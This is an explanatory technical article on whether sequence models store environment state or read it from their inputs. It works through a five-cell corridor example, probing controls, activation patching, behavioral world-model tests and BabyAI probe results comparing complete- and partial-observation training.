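# Do sequence models store the state of the world or read it from their inputs? Training on complete and partial observations

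## What it means to observe a state completely or in part

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in an ordered list of items, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Tokens may be words, moves in a game or the positions of a robot. These models are usually trained by next-token prediction, in which the network outputs a probability for every possible next token and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. This procedure does not explicitly train the network to represent the board, room or street that the tokens describe. Some training data describe the whole situation at every step, so the network could read it from the input. Other data give only the changes, and the network has to work out the situation from them.

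What a network can do with either kind of data depends on how it handles earlier inputs. A recurrent network keeps one vector of numbers, its hidden state, and computes each new value from the previous value and the newest token: $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$. Any earlier information used later must pass through that vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, builds up a vector at each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention, one part of each layer, brings information into this vector from earlier tokens, selected by their content, so the information doesn't have to pass through a single hidden state.

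### A walker in a corridor

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. At every step a coin toss sends a walker left or right. A step into a wall is a bump, and it leaves the walker in the same cell. Before each step the model has to predict whether a step to the left would bump and whether a step to the right would. The input never mentions the bumps themselves. (The coin matters too: a walker that steered away from walls would give away its position through its choices.)

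The state of an environment is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. Here the state is just the walker's position, since the walls never move. An observation is what the model receives at one step, which may be the full state, part of it, or only the action taken. The history is all observations and actions up to the present step.

Three models train on the same walks but receive different observations. Model A gets every move together with the position it led to. Model B gets the starting position and after that only "left" or "right". Model C gets only the moves, and its walker is equally likely to start in any of the five cells. Suppose the walker starts in cell 2, goes right four times and then left once.

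| Move | True position | Newest input to Model A | Newest input to Model B | Cells still possible for Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| right | 3 | right, 3 | right | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| right | 4 | right, 4 | right | 3, 4, 5 |
| right | 5 | right, 5 | right | 4, 5 |
| right (bump) | 5 | right, 5 | right | 5 |
| left | 4 | left, 4 | left | 4 |

Model A can predict bumps from its newest input alone, because that input contains the current position, 4. A step left bumps only in cell 1, and a step right bumps only in cell 5. The model doesn't need to distinguish cells 2, 3 and 4, because none of them touches a wall and the next input will contain the new position.

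For Model B, the newest input is the word "left", which alone doesn't show where the walker is. The walker started in cell 2 and tried four steps right, but the wall blocked the fourth, so the step left put it in cell 4 and the next step right is free. Simply adding up the moves would put the walker in cell 5 and wrongly predict that a step right will bump. To predict correctly, Model B has to account for the moves that the walls blocked.

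Model C begins with five equally likely cells. After one step right, a walker that started in cell 4 or cell 5 is in cell 5, which now has probability two fifths. That probability rises to three fifths after the second step right and four fifths after the third, and after the fourth the walker is certain to be in cell 5. From then on, Model C can predict bumps as well as Model B can. If the moves instead alternate (left, right, left, right), the walker's position never becomes certain. After every pair of moves, cell 2 has probability two fifths and cells 3, 4 and 5 have one fifth each. If the next move is then a step right, the best possible forecast is a one-in-five chance of a bump.

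### Summaries of the history

A perfect predictor doesn't have to remember every move. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history, $\varphi(h_t)$, that predicts the future as well as the whole history does:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \varphi(h_t)) = P(\text{future} \mid h_t).$$

For Model B, the current position is such a summary, because a walk that began in cell 2 and reached cell 4 after five moves has the same prospects as one that has just begun in cell 4. But the definition doesn't limit the size of a summary. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) points out that the complete history always qualifies, even though it compresses nothing.

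The smallest sufficient statistic is the causal state. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) puts two histories into the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future, and proves that the resulting classes are sufficient, minimal and unique. Its process has no inputs, but *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) notes that a similar definition covers processes with inputs, such as the walker's moves. Under that definition, Models A and B have the same five causal states, one for each cell, so the theory of optimal prediction does not distinguish between them. They differ only in how much work it takes to find out which of the five applies. Because Model C withholds one number at the start, a perfect predictor must distinguish seven times as many states. Of these 35 states, five correspond to a known position and 30 to uncertainty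 about the position.

Those 35 cases are belief states. A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, given the history:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t).$$

For Models A and B all the probability sits on one cell. For Model C it may be spread over several. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) sets out the standard result: when observations are partial, the last observation alone is generally not enough to act well, but the belief summarises the history without loss, and an agent can update it step by step. (Some papers on transformers use "belief state" more loosely, for any vector that is a sufficient statistic.)

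The distinctions a state needs to keep also depend on the task. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) separates prediction from control. An exact belief state is enough for both, but a summary that predicts future observations perfectly may still omit something that affects reward. For example, if one cell of the corridor held a coin that never appeared in the data, a model trained on bumps would not learn which cell held it.

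### Four training conditions

The corridor separates four situations. In the first, the input shows the state at every step, as for Model A. This is complete observation.

In the second, the input shows the state only once, at the start, and the model has to follow the changes from there, as Model B does. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained one model of each kind to carry out instructions in a grid world. Their first model learns $P(a_t \mid g, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$ and their second learns $P(a_t \mid g, s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$, where $g$ is the instruction, $s$ denotes states and $a$ denotes actions. The second formula differs only in leaving out every state after the first.

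In the third case, the input never shows the state, but the history determines it. Model C is in this situation after four steps right. A model would be in it from the first move if every walk in its training set began in cell 3, as is a model trained on a board game that always opens from the same position. Such a model has more to learn than Model B because it never receives an example of a state. It would even have to infer that there are five cells, based on which moves bump.

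In the fourth case, the state stays uncertain even given the whole history, as it does for Model C when the moves alternate. A model can't calculate the position from the data, so the best it can do is assign the right probability to each possible position.

The second, third and fourth conditions are all partial observation because the latest input does not fully contain the current state. They require quite different things of a model, though, and one training set can contain both the third and the fourth, as with Model C.

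### Why theory leaves the question open

With complete observation, the training objective neither requires a model to carry the state forward nor penalizes it for doing so. Model A's training loss is the same whether or not it retains the distinction between cell 2 and cell 3, because it receives the walker's position again one step later.

A model that can look back at earlier inputs also doesn't need to store the full state when the latest input lacks the answer. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a language of just two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. After the first letter the next one is always C, so a perfect next-token predictor may produce exactly the same output vector for "A" and for "B". That vector is not a sufficient statistic, because it doesn't determine the last letter. The predictor still makes no avoidable error, because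 it can read the first letter from the input when it predicts the third. A recurrent network that had merged the two cases in its hidden state could not recover the first letter. The theorem shows only that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a full summary in the vector from which the model makes its prediction. Trained transformers may still have one, there or in earlier layers.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, conclude that nothing in a transformer's design encourages it to compress its history, whereas recurrence forces compression. To encourage compression, they add a training objective in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. The prediction can fully succeed only if the current vector already holds what matters about the past. *Relational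 Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts this objective for the same reason.

Under partial observation, an agent's memory has to supply the information that its current observation lacks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes this precise for agents that bet on future events. If an agent's average regret (its shortfall against the best possible bets) is low on bets that distinguish two histories, then its memory must also distinguish them. But a transformer's memory includes its entire input, which already distinguishes all histories before the network computes anything. The theorem therefore constrains a recurrent network's hidden state but hardly constrains a transformer's residual stream at a particular token.

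The corridor shows how a model can look back at its inputs instead of carrying a state forward. A recurrent version of Model B would store a position and update it after each move, adding one but stopping at 5, or subtracting one but stopping at 1. A transformer could imitate this only by using a layer for each move. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find the position with two attention layers, however long the walk or the corridor. The first layer keeps a tally of the moves as if there were no walls. For the walk in the table, the tally runs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5. The second layer looks back for the shortest recent stretch in which the tally takes five different values, as many as there are cells. Here that stretch is the whole walk. Its highest value (6) came later than its lowest (2), so the walker was at the right-hand wall when the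 tally stood at 6. The tally has dropped by one since then, so the walker is in cell 4. The network repeats the entire calculation at the next token.

Transformers also learn to solve such tasks in practice. Liu and colleagues trained them to predict, from the moves alone, whether a walker in a nine-cell corridor was at one of its ends. The transformers reached 100% accuracy, as did an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. In a transformer trained on a corridor, the researchers found attention heads that picked out the most recent visit to either wall. This resembles the construction, though they don't claim that the network follows it exactly. The shortcuts can fail on inputs unlike the training data. On a simpler task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, the transformers lost accuracy on sequences longer than those in training and on unfamiliar counts, while the LSTM did not.

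Model B also needs less if it recalculates at every token, because it only has to arrive at "left would bump", "right would bump" or "neither". It has to use information about the position to do this, but it might never represent all five cells in one place. Partial observation therefore makes a stored global state more useful, but not necessary.

### Two expectations

One could expect a model trained on complete observations to represent the environment better than one trained on partial observations. Model A has received the true position thousands of times, and position determines everything that happens in the corridor, so a network that models its data well should come to represent it. If so, Model A's later layers should represent all five cells at least as clearly as Model B's do. Model A should also be able to keep track of the position for a while if the positions stopped arriving,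 by updating the last one it received.

Alternatively, Model A might learn to look the position up. Its later layers would then hold only what is needed for the next output, without distinguishing cells 2, 3 and 4, and it would fail once the positions were no longer given. Model B, which can't look the position up, would have the fuller map. Yun and colleagues speculate that something similar may explain differences between their two models. They suggest that the model with complete observations can "access" the current state in its input, while the other has to encode it, so the first may concentrate on the details that matter for its next action.

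Distinguishing these expectations takes some care, because a position that is already in the input will appear in the network's activations whether or not the network uses it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this point in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* about any representation that researchers could have extracted just as easily from the raw data. The required output matters too, because if Model A had to predict the walker's next position instead of the next bump, it would need to distinguish all five cells at every step, even if it only read them from its input.

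## How to test whether a state is stored or read from the input

### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers usually look for a state inside a network with a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the environment from the network's activations. For the corridor, they would run the trained model, with its weights frozen, on thousands of walks. At each step they would record one vector $h$ from the residual stream, at a chosen layer and token, and label it with the walker's true cell. They would then train the probe on most of the walks and test it on the rest.

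A linear probe gives each cell a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{cell} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. The hidden layer lets the probe combine entries of $h$ in ways that a weighted sum can't. Training adjusts only the probe's weights. The usual score is the share of correct answers, which in the corridor must exceed the 20% a probe would get by always naming the same cell. For a continuous property, the probe is a regression and its score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

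In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) use a typical current method. They train probes at nine points in an eight-layer transformer, on about 1.2 million pairs of activations and states. Their MLP probes have one hidden layer of 128 units.

### Why success means less when the input contains the state

Model A receives the walker's position at every step. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the embedding for cell 4 differs from the one for cell 3. A linear probe can therefore identify the cell before the first layer runs. Because later layers only add to this vector, a copy of the position may remain at the last layer.

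Model B's activations might hold only the starting cell and the moves. A powerful enough probe could still output the correct position by calculating it from those.

Li and colleagues raised the problem that researchers might extract the state just as easily from the raw inputs, and partial observation doesn't rule this out. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that if a system's state consists of $n$ numbers, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity contain a smooth one-to-one copy of the full state.

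### Controls for a probe

The observation baseline trains the same probe on the raw inputs to check whether the state can be read directly from them. For Model A, the baseline scores 100% from the newest input alone, so a perfect probe score at that token isn't evidence that the model computed anything. For Model B, the baseline should include the whole input history. A linear probe on that history can add the moves to the starting cell, which gives the right answer until the first bump. A probe on Model B's activations has to score higher than this baseline.

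Raw inputs and activations differ in size, however, so the two probes have different numbers of weights. A random-weights baseline avoids this problem by probing an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy can score well because it still mixes earlier inputs into each vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained recurrent network. The two trained layers of ELMo, a 2018 language model, gave 97.2% and 96.6%. If the trained network scores clearly higher, training made the property easier to extract. But this baseline can't detect a lookup in Model A, because the trained and untrained copies would both score close to 100%.

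Another baseline always answers with the starting state. For Model B, that answer is right half the time after two moves and 37.5% of the time after four. In an environment where each action changes only one object among many, it could stay almost right for much longer. A model that tracks nothing might then get a high average score, so it helps to separately score the parts of the state that have changed.

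Probes can also memorize. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Knowledge of grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, the probes scored as follows:

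| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe did almost no better on the real task but was far better at memorizing. Limiting a probe's size therefore makes its success more informative, although a linear probe will miss anything the network stores nonlinearly.

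*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like natural language, since a pure memorizer solves them best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the activations come from an untrained network, so that accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, and finds this measure stable across ten probe settings. In the corridor, control tasks built on the newest input would be nearly useless because Model A's moves and positions form only eight combinations, which any probe could memorize.

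What a probe can find depends on how much it reads at once, as well as on its size. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) looked for hidden blocks in a video model's memory. A probe limited to single cells found 66% of the blocks, while one that read the whole grid found 89%.

Researchers can also test the model at a token where the input doesn't yet contain the answer. If Model A receives each move and each position as separate tokens, the input doesn't yet include the new position at the move token. If a probe could decode the new position from the model's activations there, but the same probe could not decode it from the raw inputs, that would suggest the model had combined the old position with the move.

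Comparing probe accuracy across layers also helps. In Model B, accuracy that starts near the observation baseline and then rises above it suggests that the network calculates the state. When accuracy is perfect from the embedding onward, as in Model A, the probe may only be reading a copy of the input that the layers have preserved. Small differences between layers are harder to interpret. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe even if the layer doesn't represent grammar any better.

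### Changing the activations

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Steering moves the activations along the directions that the probe has learned. If a linear regression probe predicts the state as $Wh + b$, the smallest change that makes it predict a target state $s^*$ is

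$$h^* = h + W^{+}(s^* - Wh - b),$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. With an MLP probe there is no such formula, so researchers take many small steps that each bring the probe's prediction closer to the target. This is how the first experiments on the board game Othello edited a model's board. A transformer may write the state into the residual stream at several layers, as Li and colleagues note, so one edit might not be enough. If the output follows the edit, later layers depend on those directions. Failure is weaker evidence, and Brodjian and colleagues could sometimes set a model's state by another method when steering failed.

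Activation swapping, also known as activation patching, uses activations that the model produced on real inputs. Researchers run the model on two inputs with different states, copy a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and check which state the output matches. The vector also carries any other differences between the runs, so the two inputs should differ in as little else as possible.

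Amnesic probing removes information instead. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until a probe could do no better than guess the most common label. It then measured how well BERT, a language model from 2018, still predicted words. Removing information about detailed parts of speech from BERT's final layer cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so the number of directions deleted explains part of the drop, but not all of it.

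The starts of phrases gave the opposite result. A probe found them with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing this information did not harm word prediction (94.2% against 94.0%). Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network never used the information. The network may have used it in an earlier layer, and the method removes only what a linear probe can find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behavior. This is an obvious risk with complete observation, because a transformer can read the position from the input again.

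Researchers can prevent a model from rereading earlier inputs by blocking attention to earlier tokens, or by giving it only the last few inputs. If Model A forecasts bumps equally well from its newest input alone, it doesn't need the history. Blocking this attention only in the later layers is more informative for Model B. If the model can still forecast bumps, the earlier layers must already have gathered the necessary information at the newest token. Researchers can similarly test a recurrent network by resetting its hidden state partway through a walk. In each case, a model might fail only because the test creates conditions that never occurred in training.

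### A conflict test in the corridor

One can separate lookup from storage by making the input and the activations disagree. Suppose every step in the corridor ends with an extra token, "?", where the model predicts whether moving left would bump and whether moving right would. At each step, Model A then receives the move, the position and "?". Take two walks that start in cell 2 and end with a move right. In the first, the walker goes left, left, right, right and finishes in cell 3. In the second, it goes right four times and finishes in cell 5.

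The next test runs Model A on the first walk but, at the final "?", replaces the vector after one layer with the vector from the second walk. The input gives cell 3, where neither step would bump, but the new vector comes from cell 5, where a step right would bump. A second run makes the same swap and also stops the remaining layers from attending to earlier tokens.

| Forecast after the swap | Forecast with attention blocked too | Likely explanation |
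|---|---|---|
| Right bumps | Right bumps | Later layers use the position in the swapped vector |
| Neither bumps | Right bumps | The vector holds the position, but later layers look it up again in the input |
| Neither bumps | Neither bumps | The vector doesn't hold the position at this layer, or the changes have damaged the calculation |

"Neither bumps" is the correct prediction for three of the five cells, so a damaged network might produce it by default. The reverse swap, from cell 3 into the walk that ends in cell 5, guards against this because a model that reads the state from its input must predict a bump.

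The result also depends on the layer at which the vector is swapped. In early layers the swap may have no effect, because the network has not yet brought the position to "?". After the last layer the swapped vector always determines the forecast, because the forecast depends on nothing else. Even a model that looks up the position again at every step will therefore follow the swap at some layer. Following the swap shows that the later layers use the vector, but not that the model carried the position over from an earlier step.

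To test this in Model B, one can swap the vectors at all the tokens of the fourth step and then add another step right. A model that updates a stored position would start from cell 5, bump, and predict another bump on the right. A model that recomputes its position from the original moves would arrive in cell 4 and predict no bump.

Model A is harder to test this way because its next input would give the true position, cell 4, and even a model that stores its position should update it to match. The experimenter would have to replace that input position with a blank. If Model A then predicted a bump, that would be good evidence that it had carried cell 5 forward. A prediction of no bump would be ambiguous, because its training data contained no blanks.

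### Testing behavior instead of activations

Researchers can also test for a state without examining the network's internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, rely on the principle that two histories leading to the same state must allow the same continuations, while histories leading to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though not necessarily in the next token. In the corridor, for example, the bump forecast is the same in cells 3 and 4 but differs after a step right.

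Checking only whether the next token is legal can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the game, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state, samples 30 continuations that the model generates after the first, and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%, and it fails the pair if it rejects any of the 30. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and continuations that are legal in only one of those states. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the history that makes them legal and rejects after the other.

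They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and then only compass directions, so these models were in the same situation as Model B. One set of routes followed shortest paths, another followed shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, and a third followed random paths.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
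|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe could find the current intersection even in models that treated two routes to it very differently. The low recall of the first two models may partly reflect their training data, since a model trained on shortest paths should give a legal but roundabout turn a low probability. That explanation doesn't apply to the model trained on random walks, which included all kinds of turns. That model scored 100% on compression when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% with longer continuations.

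The failures had practical effects. When Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, only 6% of the shortest-path model's routes remained valid, while all of the random-walk model's routes did. Similarly, an Othello model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and one trained on random legal games scored 0.98, although both received only the moves. What a model learns thus depends on both how varied its data are and how much of the state they show.

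The researchers also gave seating puzzles to large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B.

A model could pass these tests without storing the state. Model A could look up its position instead, because two walks that end in cell 4 also end with the same position in the input. Li and colleagues make a related objection, that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences without having anything worth calling a model of the game.

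Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a network learns a new task. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labeled histories. If the network has a bias toward the true states, it should extend each label to other histories that lead to the same state. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and calculate two scores, one for treating histories that lead to the same state alike and one for telling different states apart. Each score runs from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

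One of their environments is nearly identical to the corridor. It has five cells, every walk starts in cell 1, and the input gives only legal moves (left, right or stay). All the networks had learned to predict legal moves perfectly. An LSTM scored 0.78 for treating the same cell alike and 0.92 for telling cells apart, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. The same transformer scored 0.27 and 0.74 when untrained. All five kinds of network were worse at separating the three middle cells, which allow the same moves, than at separating cells with different legal moves.

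Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the test measures what a network learns easily, not what it already stores. The scores can also be hard to reconcile with other results. Training the transformer on Othello games did not improve its scores, and its score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Yet the trained transformer learned to judge which color had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one.

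Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the positions of planets, and it learned to predict them almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different, incorrect law for each of five samples of solar systems. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to the design of the input. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated vector for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were neighbors. A linear fit to the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86.

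Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Transformers that could attend to many earlier positions predicted the next one by fitting an ellipse to them. When the researchers limited attention to the most recent positions, representations of Newton's force appeared inside the network.

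## The BabyAI experiment, with and without the intermediate states

In a grid-world experiment, Yun and colleagues trained two transformers that closely correspond to the corridor's Models A and B. Both learned to predict the next action from the same demonstrations, so this is the most direct comparison so far of complete and partial observation. The trained models held different information, but part of the difference reversed in a harder grid world.

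### The grid world

BabyAI is a research platform in which an agent follows simple English instructions, such as "go to the grey key", by turning, moving forward and handling objects on a grid. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) describes how the platform normally shows the agent only the part of the grid visible from its position. Yun and colleagues instead gave their models the whole grid, with the type and color of the object in every cell.

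The experiment used two BabyAI levels. GoToLocal is a single room of 8 × 8 cells, including the walls, and the agent only has to reach one of the objects. MiniBossLevel has 9 × 9 cells divided into four rooms with lockable doors, and one instruction can combine several tasks, such as opening a door and then putting a key next to a ball. For each level, BabyAI's bot produced a million successful trajectories for training.

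Type and color may not make up the full state, because the agent's movement also depends on which way it faces and whether a door is locked. *Learning Planning Abstractions from Language* (2024) uses a BabyAI encoding in which each cell has a third number for properties such as whether a door is locked. If Yun's inputs had no equivalent, even the model with complete observations had to infer some of the state from its history.

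### What each model receives

A small convolutional network turns each layout of the grid into a vector of 768 numbers, which enters the transformer as one token. The transformer has six layers and eight attention heads. The Complete-State model receives the instruction and every state and action so far. The Missing-State model receives the instruction, the actions so far and only the first state.

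Yun and colleagues found that the second task was too hard in this form, because the model had too little information to work out what the instructions meant. So in half of the training examples, they added the last state before the agent finished. That state might show that an agent told to go to the grey key had ended up beside one particular object. In the navigation tests, the model received only the first state.

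For the Complete-State model, the tokens come in this order, where $g$ is the instruction, $s$ a state and $a$ an action:

$$g,\; s_1,\; \text{start marker},\; s_2,\; a_1,\; s_3,\; a_2,\; \ldots$$

In the input sequence, each new state comes just before the action that produced it. When the model predicts $a_2$ at the token for $a_1$, it has therefore already received $s_2$, the state in which the agent will take that action. The probe uses the activations at the same token to reconstruct $s_2$, which the Complete-State model can get from the previous token.

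The token for $a_1$, however, contains only an action. If a probe on the Complete-State model finds the layout there, attention has probably copied it from the previous token. The probe scores therefore measure how much of the layout the model brings to the position where it predicts the next action, not how much it can access, since the whole layout remains available one token earlier. The Missing-State model has no such token, so the current layout has to come from the first layout and the actions.

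The probe is a two-layer MLP. Yun and colleagues trained it on the same million trajectories as the models and tested it on 100,000 others. They scored the agent's location by accuracy, and object types and colors by mean average precision. For each type, average precision measures how well the probe ranks the cells that contain that type above the cells that don't, and the final score is the mean over all types. Rare objects therefore count as much as the empty cells that fill most of the board. They scored the whole board and, separately, the 3 × 3 neighborhood around the agent.

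### What the probes found

These are the results for GoToLocal. Each score comes from the layer that scored best, so scores in the same row may come from different layers.

| GoToLocal | Agent location | Board: type | Board: color | Neighborhood: type | Neighborhood: color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the first state | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Complete-State, untrained | 10.2 | 27.4 | 21.2 | 47.7 | 31.7 |
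| Complete-State, trained | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Missing-State, untrained | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Missing-State, trained | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

Both trained models score far above their untrained copies. The Missing-State model leads on the agent's location and on the whole board, most clearly on color. The Complete-State model leads by eight or nine points on the agent's immediate surroundings.

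In MiniBossLevel, the Complete-State model leads on everything:

| MiniBossLevel | Agent location | Board: type | Board: color | Neighborhood: type | Neighborhood: color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the first state | 19.1 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Complete-State, untrained | 19.5 | 26.6 | 32.5 | 49.7 | 35.1 |
| Complete-State, trained | 99.7 | 66.9 | 44.4 | 98.5 | 71.9 |
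| Missing-State, untrained | 15.8 | 26.3 | 32.5 | 49.9 | 35.2 |
| Missing-State, trained | 99.0 | 61.6 | 41.1 | 74.7 | 47.1 |

In the more complex level, the Complete-State model leads by only three to five points on the whole board but by about 24 on the neighborhood. Its better representation of the neighborhood is therefore the only difference found in both levels, since the Missing-State model represents the whole board better only in the simpler one.

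In GoToLocal, the Complete-State model's activations contain less and less information about the whole board from the bottom layer to the top. In the Missing-State model, information about the whole board increases while information about the neighborhood declines. Yun and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of the Complete-State model mainly determine the next action, while those of the Missing-State model mainly infer the current state.

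The Missing-State trend seems odd because the neighborhood is part of the board. A probe that could recover the board and the agent's location could in principle pick out the nine cells around the agent. If the neighborhood score falls while the other two rise, the probe probably isn't doing this. In that case, the scores depend on how the model represents information as well as how much it represents.

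### Testing the lookup explanation

Yun and colleagues suggest that the Complete-State model looks up the current state instead of encoding all of it, and an experiment in their appendix tests this fairly directly. They trained a probe on the vector that the convolutional network passes to the transformer, before any attention. This vector encodes the current layout for the Complete-State model but always encodes the first layout for the Missing-State model, so there the probe has to predict the current layout from the first.

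| GoToLocal | Agent location | Board: type | Board: color | Neighborhood: type | Neighborhood: color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-State, before the transformer | 100.0 | 73.0 | 78.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Complete-State, action token | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Missing-State, before the transformer | 26.6 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 33.2 |
| Missing-State, action token | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

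In the Complete-State model, almost everything about the neighborhood reaches the action token, but the score for the whole board drops by 16 points for type and 30 for color. A selective lookup should produce this pattern, which is the study's best evidence for the proposed explanation. Yun and colleagues describe the transformer as discarding irrelevant information. More exactly, the information either doesn't reach the action token or reaches it in a form the probe can't decode. Later layers could still retrieve it from the state token.

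*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for IRIS, a model that simulates Atari games. A probe recovers the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.83 before IRIS's transformer and 0.85 inside it. The transformer retains the ball's position much as the BabyAI model retains the agent's location, and both details matter for what the models have to predict. The Atari result doesn't show what happens to details that matter less for prediction.

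The MiniBossLevel result is harder to reconcile with the lookup explanation. The Complete-State model can look up the current state there too, but it holds slightly more of the whole board than the Missing-State model does. Yun and colleagues conjecture that this is because it has access to the current state at every step and the layout is more complex. But they also used that access to explain why the same model held less of the board in GoToLocal, so access alone can't predict which outcome to expect.

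The demands of the task could explain this. An agent in GoToLocal needs to know where its target is and what blocks its path, and distant objects rarely matter. In MiniBossLevel it may have to find a key, a door and a ball in different rooms, so its next action depends on more of the board. The Missing-State model also has more changes to follow, because objects move and doors open. Both effects would favor the Complete-State model. The probe on the vector before the transformer could help separate them, but the published comparison covers only GoToLocal.

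### How much is tracking, and how much is the first layout?

Always answering with the first layout scores 82.2 for object types on the GoToLocal board, compared with 64.4 for the Missing-State model and 56.6 for the Complete-State model. This rule also scores higher than either model on color, and on both whole-board measures in MiniBossLevel.

It does so well because the objects in GoToLocal normally stay where they are while the agent walks to one of them. If the agent counts as one of the six object types, a rule that always placed the other five correctly but almost never the agent would score about 83, close to the actual 82.2. A model that kept the first layout and updated only the agent's position would score nearly 100. The whole-board score therefore mostly measures how well a model remembers objects that haven't moved.

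On this reading, the Missing-State model does nearly the opposite of the baseline. It follows the agent, the only thing that moves, with 99.5% accuracy, compared with the baseline's 7.4%, but the probe only partly recovers the stationary objects. Updating the agent's location counts as tracking because the input never gives the new location and the untrained copy reaches only 10.2%. The whole-board score of 64.4 is not evidence that the model tracks the objects.

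*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score achievable from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the score achievable from the whole input. In GoToLocal, the first state and the actions should determine the current state, so the ceiling is close to 100. If the floor is what the first state alone predicts, the Missing-State model covers about 99% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the agent's location, but scores below the floor on the whole board. Garg points out that a score below the floor can't demonstrate that a model has further information, but doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

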